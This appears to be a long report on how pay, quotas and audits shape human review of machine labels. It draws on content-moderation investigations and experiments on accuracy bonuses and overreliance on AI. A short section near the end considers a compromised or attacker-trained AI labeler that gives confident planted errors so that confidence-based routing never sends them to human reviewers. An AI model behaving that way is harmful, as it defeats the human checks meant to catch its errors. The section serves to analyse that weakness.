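Discounting the machine's label puts the careful pair slightly ahead. When the machine is nearly always right, reviewers have few chances to show independent judgment, so a vendor would probably need several hundred items from each person to tell careful reviewers from careless ones. A careful reviewer also gets no credit when paired with a colleague who approves everything. If most of the workforce is careless, the few people who catch errors will score almost as badly as everyone else.

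The stronger of the method's two guarantees covers any kind of cheating, but it holds only if the requester's own copy of the model's answers accounts for nearly everything the cheaters' answers have in common with the truth and with one another. That condition failed in tests with five language models, where answers from separate runs of the same model still had something in common after the researchers accounted for a third run.

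The weaker guarantee covers people who do some items honestly and copy or guess on the rest. It requires that, after accounting for the model's answer, honest workers' answers have more in common with one another than copiers' answers have with one another or with honest workers' answers. This condition generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers.

To test how well the method finds cheaters, the researchers used real labels from two crowdsourcing datasets. One had 3,459 social media comments that workers had judged for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other had 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. Nobody knew which of the original workers had cheated, so the researchers replaced some of them with simulated cheaters that either copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer.

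On the chatbot comparisons, the new method ranked an original worker above a simulated cheater 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for correlated agreement, 65% for simple agreement and 50% expected by chance. The new method was also more reliable. In the worst tenth of trials, its rate fell to 77% or lower, while simple agreement's fell to 40% or lower, so simple agreement usually ranked the cheaters above the real workers in those trials. On the social media comments, the new method beat correlated agreement by only one or two percentage points.

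Older statistical methods often did better when there were few copiers or when the copiers used different models. Zhang, Pang and colleagues also warn that their method could reward the wrong people if language models become much better than humans at the task, because any remaining agreement among the humans might come from shared mistakes.

A vendor using pre-annotations would know exactly which label each reviewer saw, an advantage the researchers didn't have. If a reviewer's only shortcut is approving that label, their shortcut answers add no information beyond it, so the strong conditions that failed in the tests would hold for that reviewer. But the method also assumes that an honest worker's judgment and the model's answer are related only because both depend on the correct label. Reviewers who have seen the model's answer may lean toward it even when they are trying hard, which would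 leave less independent agreement to reward. The tests did not include anyone reviewing a label that was already filled in.

### Where agreement scores still help

Agreement scores are popular because they are cheap to collect and catch random clicking very well. The vendor doesn't need an answer key and only has to send some items to more than one person. On a task with four equally likely choices, someone who clicks at random will match a colleague about 25% of the time, which is easy to distinguish from careful work.

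Disagreements can also reveal unclear instructions. Meena and colleagues found that Centific's annotators kept confusing credit card numbers with bank account numbers, and social security numbers with health numbers. Each week, managers looked for the causes of disagreements and revised the instructions. In Brazilian Portuguese, the share of personal information that annotators labeled correctly rose from about 11% in a small pilot to 96% in production. The annotators also received more training, so the revised instructions weren't the only possible cause of the improvement.

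Agreement is most informative when people label an item without seeing the machine's suggestion, because the suggestion can't be the reason they agree. Even well-trained people sometimes disagree. Berzak and colleagues found 95.7% agreement on parts of speech when they controlled for the influence of a program's output. If a team of reviewers reaches 100% agreement on similar work with pre-annotations, its vendor should probably treat that more as a cause for concern than as a sign of quality.

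A vendor could hide the suggestion on a small random share of items and compare the results with the rest. If reviewers match the machine far more often when they can see its label, they are either deferring to it or learning from it, and a senior reviewer could examine the differences to find out which. This method adds a lot of labor when labeling from scratch is slow. In *Affordance2Action*, where drawing an outline takes 20 times as long as checking one, hiding the suggestion on one item in twenty would nearly double the total labor.

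As a cheaper change, the vendor can send every label that only one reviewer rejects to a senior reviewer, instead of letting the majority overrule the rejection, and count a confirmed error in the dissenter's favor. In the example with two reviewers who approve everything and one who is careful, this would raise the share of errors caught from zero to as much as 70%. The senior reviewer would also have to check some needless rejections, but this is little extra work unless the dissenter rejects good labels very often.

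## What content moderation shows about speed and accuracy targets

Content moderators decide which posts to remove from a social media platform. Like label reviewers, they make hundreds of quick decisions a day, usually for a contractor, and an auditor scores a small sample of those decisions. Reporters and researchers have described moderators' targets in much more detail than label reviewers'. The best-documented cases all involve Facebook and come from reports published between 2019 and 2022, so today's targets may be different.

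### Targets at three sites

For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, which ran a moderation site for Facebook in Phoenix. Barrett (2020) spoke to former moderators in Dublin and Tampa for *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a report from New York University's Stern business school. *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022), a Time investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of documents as well as interviews with more than a dozen workers at Sama in Nairobi.

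| Contractor and site | Speed | Accuracy target | What could happen to a moderator who fell short | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant, Phoenix | Up to 400 items a day, with questions from managers if the number fell into the 200s | 95% | Coaching, a remedial program, then dismissal | Newton |
| CPL Resources, Dublin | 30 to 60 seconds an item, or 600 to 800 items a shift | 98% | Dismissal, according to two moderators whose scores fell to the mid-90s | Barrett |
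| Sama, Nairobi | 50 seconds an item on average | 84% | A reprimand for slowness, then removal from Facebook work | Perrigo |

Sama's 50-second target was for *average handling time*, the average time a moderator spends on each item. It works as a quota, because 50 seconds an item comes to nearly 580 items in eight hours. Employees told Perrigo that the target could rise to 70 seconds or fall to 36, depending on workload and staffing. At 36 seconds, the quota would be 800 items a day. In News Sniffer's *I was a content moderator for Facebook*, a former Sama moderator also recalls that the company measured success in seconds.

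Valera Zaicev, who moderated posts in Russian and English for CPL, had to complete 60 to 80 items a day in his first year, when he worked in Facebook's own building. After he moved to a building run by CPL, the target rose to 350, which cut the time for each item from between six and eight minutes to less than 90 seconds. He told Barrett that quality falls under this kind of pressure, and that moderators typically leave up material that perhaps should come down.

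Of these reports, Zaicev's account comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, but more than his target changed. In the first building he could ask Facebook employees who knew the region, but he said his supervisors in the second didn't know the local slurs or terrorist organizations. In his first year he also had time for the library, game room and gym, so a moderate increase in his target might have taken up only free time. The actual increase was more than fourfold and probably took up more than that.

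In Phoenix, moderators officially had no quota, but managers tracked their output. A moderator could raise a hand to ask a more knowledgeable colleague about a difficult post, but waiting for help took time. A reviewer deciding whether to stop and check a doubtful label faces much the same choice.

### What the companies said about quotas

Facebook told Barrett that its contractors encourage moderators to take as much time as they need and don't enforce quotas. Ellen Silver, its vice president of operations, had made a similar claim in a 2018 blog post. A spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's parent company, told Perrigo that the company asks contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they need. But Perrigo had seen performance reviews that measured Sama's moderators against a target time. Sama did not answer his questions about targets.

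Facebook may not have set the 50-second target itself. One moderator, whom Perrigo calls Idris, said the pressure came from Sama's managers, who always gave the excuse that the client had seen his handling time was high. A Facebook executive also told Barrett that the contractors run the sites day to day. A client can apparently create a quota just by monitoring handling times.

The moderators who spoke to these writers may have been unhappier than most, and some of Barrett's interviewees were suing the companies. A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that the stories he had heard did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. When he visited Phoenix at Facebook's invitation, he spoke with five workers who had volunteered to talk. Their boss sat beside them, and they said they felt safe and supported.

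### How auditors produce an accuracy score

Each week, Facebook randomly chose 50 or 60 of a Phoenix moderator's about 1,500 decisions. A Cognizant auditor, who earned a dollar more an hour than the moderator, judged the posts again. Facebook employees then checked some of the auditor's decisions. A moderator who removed a post for the "wrong" reason lost a point even if the auditor agreed that it should come down.

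A sample this small makes the score depend heavily on luck. With 55 decisions, a moderator can make at most two errors and still meet the 95% target. Someone who agrees with the auditors 97% of the time over the long run would still miss the target in about 23% of weeks.

The site as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Cognizant's Tampa site had a 98% target, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019), which summarizes a later investigation by The Verge. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that the Tampa site regularly missed this target, which would allow only one error in a sample of 55.

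Moderators could appeal errors, which they called getting the point back. Clifford Jeudy, who worked in Tampa, told Barrett that he got about two thirds of his errors overturned, which would raise an initial score of 94% to 98%. The auditors may often have been wrong, or persistent arguing may have paid off. In either case, the final score depended partly on how well a moderator handled appeals.

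### Judging the auditor instead of the post

One Phoenix moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as accurate. Other agreement scores have the same weakness, but here one auditor's opinion usually decides the score, so moderators have a reason to learn what the auditor thinks.

A moderator who is fairly sure that a post breaks the rules, but knows that the auditor lets similar posts stay 70% of the time, is more likely to protect their score by leaving it up. Christopher Gray, a Dublin moderator, once removed a picture of an apparently lifeless baby with an adult's foot on its chest. The auditor disagreed that the baby was clearly dead and marked the decision as an error, and the picture went back up. Gray could have protected his score the next time by leaving up a similar picture, whatever he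 thought it showed.

The rule about reasons makes leaving a post up even safer. Say a moderator thinks there is a 55% chance that the auditor would remove a post and, if so, a 70% chance that they would both choose the same reason. Removing the post then has a 38.5% chance of matching the auditor, compared with 45% for leaving it up. So the moderator does better by leaving the post up, even though the auditor would probably remove it. Choosing a reason also takes a little extra work, as supplying the right figure did in the emissions experiment.

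These calculations follow from the scoring rule, but moderators may rarely have thought this way. The evidence is clearer that some tried to change auditors' minds. An auditor in Phoenix, whom Newton calls Randy, said that five or six times in a year, moderators tried to intimidate him into reversing a decision, and that he sometimes found them waiting at his car. He started bringing a gun to work. Cognizant said it would investigate the safety problems moderators had described, and that bringing a gun broke its rules.

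The accuracy score also gave some moderators a reason to look more closely. Facebook's software let them blur disturbing videos or watch them in black and white, but one Sama employee told Perrigo that he avoided these options because he might misjudge something and lose points. An accuracy score can encourage care, at least where the auditor's judgment is sound, but this moderator had to watch the worst videos in full color to protect his score.

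### How machine decisions reach a moderator

Of the hate speech that Facebook removed or covered in the first quarter of 2020, AI flagged 88.8% before any user reported it, according to figures in Barrett. For bullying and harassment, the figure was only 15.6%.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a program of the same name that Facebook's researchers built to simulate the company's moderation queues. Each review request is a *job*. A user's report creates a job, and so does a flag from a classifier, a model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule. Two reports about one post can create two jobs.

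Software then sorts the jobs into queues by features such as language and suspected violation. Each moderator gets the highest-priority job in the queues they have the skills to handle, and either clears the post, passes it to someone else or takes action against it. The researchers suggest valuing a review by how much harm it prevents for the time it takes, with harm estimated from the severity of the post and how many people will probably see it.

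A moderator reviewing a queue of suspected hate speech therefore starts with a hint about what might be wrong. This hint is weaker than a pre-annotation, because a flag only marks a post as possibly breaking a rule. But it could still influence a moderator who has less than a minute to decide.

The simulation also helps explain why managers care about a few seconds. In one example, moving a queue to moderators in Texas raises the total work from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, with 1,660 hours of moderators' time available. That 3% increase raises the average time from a job's arrival to a decision from about 3 minutes to 22. A manager in that position could undo most of the delay by cutting a 50-second handling time by 1.5 seconds, though these are simulated results and a real site might behave differently.

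Sama's moderators also relied on what AI had not flagged. Facebook's guidelines told them to watch only the first 15 seconds of a video before approving it if the title, transcript, top comments and thumbnail looked innocent and neither users nor AI had flagged a specific point. For a two-hour video, that is about 0.2% of the running time. The lack of a flag thus became a reason not to watch the rest, much like approving a pre-annotation without checking it, although here the shortcut was company policy.

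Perrigo found several long videos in which hate speech or incitement appeared well after the beginning. In one two-hour video, a man speaking Amharic called anyone married to members of two Ethiopian ethnic groups a traitor. An Ethiopian group said it had reported the video, but the video stayed up for at least three more months. Perrigo suggests that the 15-second rule might explain such cases, though he doesn't show that a moderator applied it to this video. Meta said the rule let moderators use their judgment and avoid wasting time on long videos that didn't appear to break any rules.

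Makhijani and colleagues explain that Facebook also had to divide moderators' time between enforcing its rules and labeling content to train its classifiers. If moderators bring hurried habits to that labeling, their mistakes could affect what the classifiers flag for later moderators. The moderators' accounts mostly describe enforcement, so they don't show whether labeling had the same targets.

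### Experiments with AI suggestions

Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Participants used a five-point scale to show which side they supported. One group worked alone, and the other saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written these suggestions from real moderators' judgments to make sure they were good.

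People working alone showed five biases in favor of the more powerful side. The supposed AI's suggestions mostly helped, weakening four biases and removing another, but they also strengthened one and introduced a new one. Because the suggestions were deliberately good, the experiment can't show how many bad ones people would have approved.

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tried a different division of labor by having 240 crowdworkers write keyword rules for when to trust a model that detects toxic comments. A worker might search for an insult, see that the model classified those comments well, and let it act on any comment containing that word.

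Adding the rules made the model's flags more reliable. The combination also beat simple keyword rules with no model, but only when the model was trained on comments from the same community. People don't have to approve each comment under this system, so they can't save time by skipping individual checks. But a careless rule could affect thousands of comments at once.

Lai and colleagues also tried a version of their model on a Reddit forum, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. Paid reviewers usually can't get a bad labeling model switched off.

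### How far the comparison goes

Moderation and label review share speed targets, sampled audits and long runs of yes-or-no decisions. The moderators' accounts are good evidence of how such targets change a job. Asking for help takes time that workers need to meet their speed targets, and disputing a score can become part of the work. A client can say there is no quota while its contractor enforces one. None of this depends on the content of the posts, so it could easily happen to label reviewers too.

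Content moderation is a much weaker guide to which kind of mistake hurried label reviewers make. They save time by agreeing with the machine, but a moderator who agrees with a flag usually has to remove the post and choose a reason. Leaving the post up means rejecting the flag.

| A moderator who doesn't look | Harmful posts left up | Harmless posts removed | Machine errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
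| Leaves everything up | 40 | 0 | 60 of 60 |
| Removes everything | 0 | 60 | 0 of 60 |

Leaving a flagged post up means rejecting the flag. In the terms used for label review, a moderator who leaves everything up therefore catches every wrong flag but also overcorrects every good one. Zaicev says that rushed moderators leave up bad posts, which is closer to overcorrection than undercorrection, at least for posts that a machine flagged. His account therefore isn't evidence that haste makes people approve wrong labels.

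Hurried moderators and label reviewers may both prefer the answer that is usually right and takes the least work. A policy manager in Phoenix told Newton that most of the posts his team reviewed were mild. If nine out of ten were harmless, a moderator who left everything up would score 90% and pass Sama's 84% target. A manager would probably notice a moderator who never removed anything, but not one who removed the clear violations and left up every doubtful post.

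Distressing content also gives moderators a reason to hurry that most label reviewers don't have. YouTube told Digital Trends that its moderators are not allowed to review content for more than five hours a day. Someone watching a video of a killing may want it to end even without a speed target, so removing the target might slow moderators less than it would slow people who check outlines of school buses.

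Moderation mistakes are also more likely to be noticed than labeling mistakes. A user can appeal when Facebook removes a post, and if a harmful post stays up, someone else may report it and create another review job. When an image is mislabeled, there is no user to appeal, and nobody outside the company is likely to see the mistake.

The accounts also don't include a measurement of how often moderators wrongly approved AI flags. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that Facebook's moderators were wrong in more than 10% of cases, which Barrett estimates would be 300,000 mistakes a day. This error rate covers both harmful posts left up and harmless posts removed, and it isn't broken down by how long moderators had to decide.

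Sama's target moved between 36 and 70 seconds, so Facebook could have compared how many wrong flags moderators upheld at each target. The records that went into QUEST included each job's source, classifier score, handling time and final label. Makhijani and colleagues also mention another Facebook system, CLARA, that estimates how often reviewers make each kind of mistake. The comparison would have had to allow for the possibility that busy weeks bring different posts, but it would still have been far better evidence than anyone outside the company has.

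## Do bonuses for accuracy reduce wrong approvals?

An *accuracy bonus* is extra pay for a correct final label, whether or not the machine was right. It widens the gap between what right and wrong answers earn, so under the acceptance rule people should check more. The labels improve only if checking leads to better answers. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, a 2015 study of online piecework by Chien-Ju Ho and three coauthors, found that paying for performance raised quality only on tasks where more effort produced better work, according to a summary by Holstein and colleagues. For example, a proofreader can find more typos by reading a page twice, but spending more time on a Portuguese text won't help someone who doesn't know the language translate it.

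Experiments with AI suggestions have since given mixed results. The bonus for top performers in the emissions experiment made no meaningful difference, but other bonuses changed people's behavior a great deal.

### Fifty cents a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest case of accuracy bonuses reducing wrong approvals. Crowdworkers had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people followed, which is the undercorrection rate.

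In the fourth of five studies, 114 people worked on hard 50-by-50-square mazes. Everyone earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Half of the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit. The rest also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

People followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid 1 cent. The estimated effect was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.46. These figures appear to be in log-odds, a scale statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, someone who followed half of the wrong suggestions at 1 cent would follow about 28% of them at 50 cents (95% interval 19% to 40%).

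Highlighting the route, which made the errors easier to see, apparently had a larger effect than multiplying the pay by 50. Its estimated effect was 2.47, which would take the same person from 50% to about 8%.

The pay gap was unusually large. The session seems to have had 16 test mazes, so the half that paid 50 cents each was worth up to $4, as much as the usual fee for taking part in these studies, and the half that paid 1 cent each was worth up to 8 cents. Only about four of the suggestions were wrong, so each person had few chances to overrely. The researchers deliberately gave everyone both rates because people judge gains against a reference point. After earning 50 cents a maze, a person may not bother to try for 1 cent. No group worked without a bonus, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from people trying harder at 50 cents and how much from giving up at 1 cent.

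### The bonus that cancels the cost of effort

Holstein and colleagues asked how large a bonus would have to be to remove the bias toward accepting. Their bonus, θ (theta), goes only to someone who works out an answer independently and gets it right. The payoff from accepting the AI's answer stays the same, while the payoff from doing the work becomes

P_H × (γ + θ) − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Comparing the two payoffs and dividing by γ + β, as before, gives a new rule for when to accept:

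**P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)**

The fraction on the right is the bias. It disappears when θ × P_H equals λ, so the bonus that removes it is

**θ = λ/P_H**

The formula divides by P_H because the person receives the bonus only when they are right. The bonus therefore averages θ × P_H per attempt, which must be enough to compensate for their effort.

The reviewer in the earlier 8-cent example valued the effort at 2 cents and would accept any label at least 70% likely to be right, even though their own answers were right 90% of the time. A bonus of about 2.2 cents raises that threshold to 90%, their own accuracy. A bonus of 3.3 cents raises it to 100%. With a larger bonus, they would do better to redo every label, including those the machine was certain to get right.

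A vendor therefore has to set the amount quite precisely, using two quantities it can't easily observe. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that effort and accuracy vary between people and tasks.

### Thirty images in five minutes

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people in the United States and gave them five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each screen showed the photograph, the AI's label and one of four confidence levels, from very low to very high. Participants could accept the label or choose to classify the photograph themselves on a second screen, which showed all 16 categories but not the AI's label.

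The researchers picked ten images that people and the AI handled about equally well, ten where the AI did better and ten where people did better. Each participant worked under one of three pay schemes, with 60 people in each group:

| Scheme | Any correct answer | Extra for solving correctly | Most a person could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | None | 30 × 6p = £1.80 |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every image | 30 × 6p = £1.80 |
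| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p on the 15 images where AI confidence was below 50% | 30 × 3p + 15 × 6p = £1.80 |

Everyone also received £1 for taking part. Both bonuses greatly reduced *reliance* but barely changed accuracy. Reliance here means the share of images on which people accepted the AI's label without trying to solve the image themselves.

| Result | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
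|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI does better than people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The targeted bonus did best where it was supposed to, with a gain of more than 7 points on the images that people handle better. How the researchers chose those images implies that the AI was wrong on them, so the share of its labels that people accepted there is the study's closest measure of undercorrection. That share was 22.1% in the baseline group, 15.4% with the fixed bonus and 13.1% with the targeted one. The bonuses seem to have reduced wrong approvals, but by much less than the headline figures for reliance suggest. Most of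 the drop in acceptance came on images where accepting the AI's label was harmless or even wise. For example, where the AI did better than people, the fixed bonus cut acceptance from 73.4% to 29.7%.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down, and they reported a heavier mental load. At these averages, someone in the targeted group would produce about 15.4 correct labels and 8.2 wrong ones in five minutes, compared with 16.3 and 9.1 in the baseline group and 17.0 and 9.9 with the fixed bonus. A vendor paying for clean data might accept fewer correct labels to get fewer wrong ones, but one with a throughput quota probably wouldn't.

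### Solving an image by copying the AI

Under the fixed bonus, someone who agreed with the AI could earn 6p instead of 3p by choosing to solve the image and then picking the AI's answer from the list. Several participants said they had done this. The equivalent in annotation would be to reject a pre-annotation and then type the same label back in, which would make an approval look like an independent judgment.

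The 45.4% figure overstates the problem, though. The AI was right on about half of the images, so anyone who honestly solved every image would often agree with it. People in the baseline group had no reason to solve an image when they agreed with the AI, which kept their figure low.

The fixed bonus was probably also too high. Holstein and colleagues chose 3p so that solving everything and accepting everything would pay the same. They assumed that solving took 20 seconds an image, which would leave time for only 15 images. Getting half of those right would earn 45p, the same as accepting all 30 labels with half of them right. But people with the fixed bonus finished nearly 27 images while solving most of them. At that speed, solving everything and getting half right pays about 81p, which probably explains why so many people did it.

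### How far to trust the accuracy gain

Holstein and colleagues report that the differences in accuracy are highly statistically significant, but they seem too small for that. The overall differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the gain on the images where people do better is about a quarter of one. With 60 people in a group, chance alone could easily produce differences of either size. The analysis gave some participants more weight than others, and the significance tests may have treated that weight as extra data.

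The targeted group's accuracy on the images that carried a bonus was 53.7%, compared with 52.4% for the baseline group on the same images. That gain of 1.3 points is much smaller than 7 points, which is another reason for caution.

The weighting also affects the reliance figures, because it gives more weight to people who almost never or almost always accepted the AI's label. Averaging the three kinds of image equally gives reliance of about 48% in the baseline group, 21% in the fixed group and 33% in the targeted group, and accuracy of 64%, 64% and 68% respectively. The fall in reliance is large by either method, but the targeted bonus may have raised accuracy by one point, by four points or not at all.

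### An hour's extra pay for checking facts

Jain and colleagues tested a much bigger bonus in their fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. They offered crowdworkers an extra hour's pay for completing at least six ratings and getting 80% of them right. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident.

| What people saw | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
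|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 69.8% | Slightly lower |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The bonus seems to have made people spend longer on each sentence, but the extra time didn't raise their overall accuracy.

The one encouraging result came from unaided people, who scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it on sentences that the AI got wrong. The difference only just reached significance, and these people never saw the AI's verdict, so they could not have overrelied on it. With the same bonus, people who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did significantly worse on these sentences than unaided people. The bonus did not reduce overreliance in this group, whose task was the closest to reviewing a pre-annotation.

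The comparison isn't perfect because the groups with both AI help and a bonus took part a week after the others, and each group had different people.

Changing what the screen showed worked better. Showing only search results and quoted evidence avoided overreliance and raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people using this version scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided people. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to around 85% when the AI was right, but brought back the overreliance.

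In a later round, people from the same pool had improved with practice to 74.1% accuracy on these sentences without help, and seeing the evidence alone no longer made a significant difference. Seeing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

A vendor that hid the proposed label and showed only evidence would also lose much of the speed that makes pre-annotation attractive. In this study, people worked more slowly with every form of help than they did alone.

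### A prize nobody won

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offered a bonus in an experiment on whether people can judge answers from an AI that knows more than they do. They asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, whose first answers were right three times out of four.

Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus. The researchers would have GPT-3.5 imitate each person's way of questioning it and would pay the bonus only if this raised the model's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. Nobody earned it, although one person's dialogues raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on how accurate participants were or how far they moved toward the AI's answer. This is very little evidence about accuracy bonuses, because the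 payment didn't depend on participants' own answers.

A second study is more relevant, but it didn't assign the bonus at random. Freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 similar questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The first wave earned $17.50 a question. The second wave also earned $15 for each correct answer, on up to 45 questions, which nearly doubled what a participant could earn.

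In the control group, accuracy was 74% in both waves, about what people would have scored by accepting every answer. Among those who also had a list of research questions written by GPT-4, accuracy was 72% in the first wave and 75% in the second. The researchers also changed the instructions between waves, which could have masked a small effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

### Why some bonuses worked

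The effect of a bonus depended little on its size. A few cents greatly changed behavior in the image experiment, while an extra hour's pay had little effect on the fact-checkers and $15 per answer had no obvious effect on the freelancers.

How people earned the money fits the results better. The bonuses with clear effects paid for each correct answer. Most of those that failed required people to score above a threshold, which weakens the incentive for anyone who expects to miss it. Suppose a fact-checker rates 14 sentences in an hour, about the average, and gets 67% of such sentences right over the long run. They have about an 11% chance of reaching an 80% threshold. Working hard enough to improve to 72% would raise that chance to only about 20%, so the extra effort adds about 9 percentage points to their chance of earning a bonus of an hour's pay. The real chances were probably higher, because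 people also rated some easier sentences, but the principle still holds.

The freelancers show that paying for each answer doesn't guarantee success. Their task was hard in a way that effort couldn't easily fix. Someone who traces a maze for long enough will find the exit, but 20 minutes of searching may not teach them evidence law. Ho and coauthors described this limit. The fact-checkers' task falls between these two. They got better with practice, so the task was learnable, but offering them money couldn't make them more skilled immediately.

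Some participants may also have already been trying nearly as hard as they could. Jain and colleagues told everyone why fact-checking mattered and asked them to put quality ahead of quantity. They also paid by the hour, so taking longer over a sentence didn't reduce anyone's pay. A bonus might do more for reviewers who are paid per item and skip most checks than it did in these experiments, because they have much more room to improve, but nobody has tested this.

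Finally, a bonus that rewards the wrong thing can change behavior without improving the labels. The fixed bonus in the image experiment rewarded people for working independently, and they did so both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Paying a bonus only where people could improve on the AI seems to have worked better, but the difference was only a few percentage points and is uncertain.

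These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a single explanation. Most plausibly, a bonus reduces wrong approvals when it pays per item and the reviewer could find the error but isn't already looking for it. Such a bonus might help reviewers catch bad outlines of school buses, but probably not errors that break a technical definition.

Accuracy bonuses may also do less in ordinary annotation than they did in the mazes because, as with payments for spot-checked labels, reviewers can earn most of the money by approving everything when the machine is usually right. In the mazes, the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, so at 50 cents per correct answer, perfect checking earned an average of about 12.5 cents more per answer than approving everything. If 5% of pre-annotations were wrong, it would earn only 2.5 cents more.

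### Confident errors and the targeted bonus

The targeted bonus depends on the AI's confidence reliably indicating where it might be wrong. Holstein and colleagues say that anyone using the bonus would have to verify this first. If a compromised AI labeler reported high confidence in its planted errors, a reviewer would earn no bonus for checking them. This is an inference from the pay rule, since the experiment used a model that had not been compromised.

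The rule could give reviewers less reason to check confident labels. To keep the maximum pay equal, the researchers cut the reward for a correct answer from 6p to 3p. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time, values the effort of checking a label at 1p and faces no penalty for mistakes. At 6p they would accept any label at least 73% likely to be right, and at 3p any label at least 57% likely. The participants instead accepted fewer labels than the baseline group, even where the AI did better than people. Still, they accepted 45.2% of the AI's labels when no bonus was available and 10.1% when one was. A vendor could avoid the cut by adding the bonus on top of normal pay, but reviewers would still earn nothing extra for catching confident errors.

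Jain and colleagues' best system relies even more on confidence. Out of 1,918 sentences, it sends people only the 280 that the AI is least certain about and accepts the AI's rating on the rest. With evidence on the screen and several people voting on each sentence, this raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3%, so it works well for a model that no one has tampered with. But the system measures confidence by running the model up to 50 times and checking how often its answers agree. If an attacker trained the model to give the same wrong answer every time, that answer would get a perfect confidence score and no reviewer would see the sentence.

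## Paying reviewers to catch errors

When the machine is usually right, an accuracy bonus mostly pays reviewers for labels that needed no correction. A vendor could target errors more directly with an *error bounty*, extra pay for each confirmed machine error a reviewer catches, or with a penalty for each one they miss. It could also change how it pays for ordinary work so that reviewers lose less pay when they take time to check.

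| Design | What it rewards | What it costs | How a reviewer could game it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay with no cap or quota | Nothing directly, but checking no longer lowers pay | Several times more per label than approval on sight | Approve quickly, then sit idle | Indirect: factory workers on hourly wages made more defects once an output bonus began |
| Extra paid time for corrections | Fixing an error after noticing it | The extra minutes, and checks that the corrections were needed | Change labels that were already right | Indirect: people rejected fewer labels when they had to supply the right answer |
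| Penalty for missed errors | Avoiding wrong approvals | Audits, and higher base pay to make up for the risk | Reject anything doubtful, or abandon the account after a large fine | Indirect: typists made fewer mistakes when small fines came with frequent checks |
| Error bounty | Finding errors | The bounties, and someone to confirm each catch | Flag everything, or skim for obvious errors | Indirect: a bonus for solving images independently changed behavior far more than accuracy |
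| Pay based on gold items | Care on every item, if reviewers can't recognize the gold ones | Making gold items and replacing them | Share the answers, or take care only on suspected gold items | One test with 90 people, which had no group without the bonus |
| Judging before seeing the AI label | Nothing extra, but approval without thought becomes harder | Close to the cost of labeling from scratch | Enter a quick guess, then switch to the AI's label | Under time pressure, people followed 44% of bad recommendations instead of 59% |

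Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of work, or from experiments that tested something slightly different. The costs of each design and the ways to game it are largely inferred from its rules.

### Paying for corrections, or asking for an answer first

Paying reviewers for correction time covers very little of the extra work of checking labels properly. In the invented example, approving a label takes 10 seconds and checking one properly takes 63 on average. Of the 53 extra seconds, 50 are spent looking and only 3 correcting, because one label in twenty is wrong.

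Suppose the vendor pays 60 cents for each correction, which is what a fast reviewer earns in a minute. Someone who checks everything would earn about $7.43 an hour instead of $5.71, while someone who approves everything would still earn $36. The payment would at least remove a reason to ignore an error the reviewer has already noticed.

Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's label has a different effect, because they can't approve a label they haven't seen. Holstein and colleagues cite evidence that people show more brain activity when they work alone before getting AI help than when they get it immediately. More brain activity doesn't necessarily mean more caught errors, but the alien puzzle results also suggest that answering first helps. The drawback is that reviewers have to label every item from scratch, which loses most of the time pre-annotation saves.

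### How large a fine or bounty would have to be

The vendor in the invented example pays $0.10 an item, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Suppose it audits a random 10% of items and the auditor is always right. Assume also that a full check finds every error and a quick approval finds none.

A reviewer who approves everything gets through 360 items an hour and misses 18 errors, of which the audit finds 1.8 on average. If each one costs the reviewer a fine *F*, approving and checking pay the same when

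$36 − 1.8*F* = $5.71

so the fine has to be about $16.80. That is the pay for 168 items, or almost three hours of careful work.

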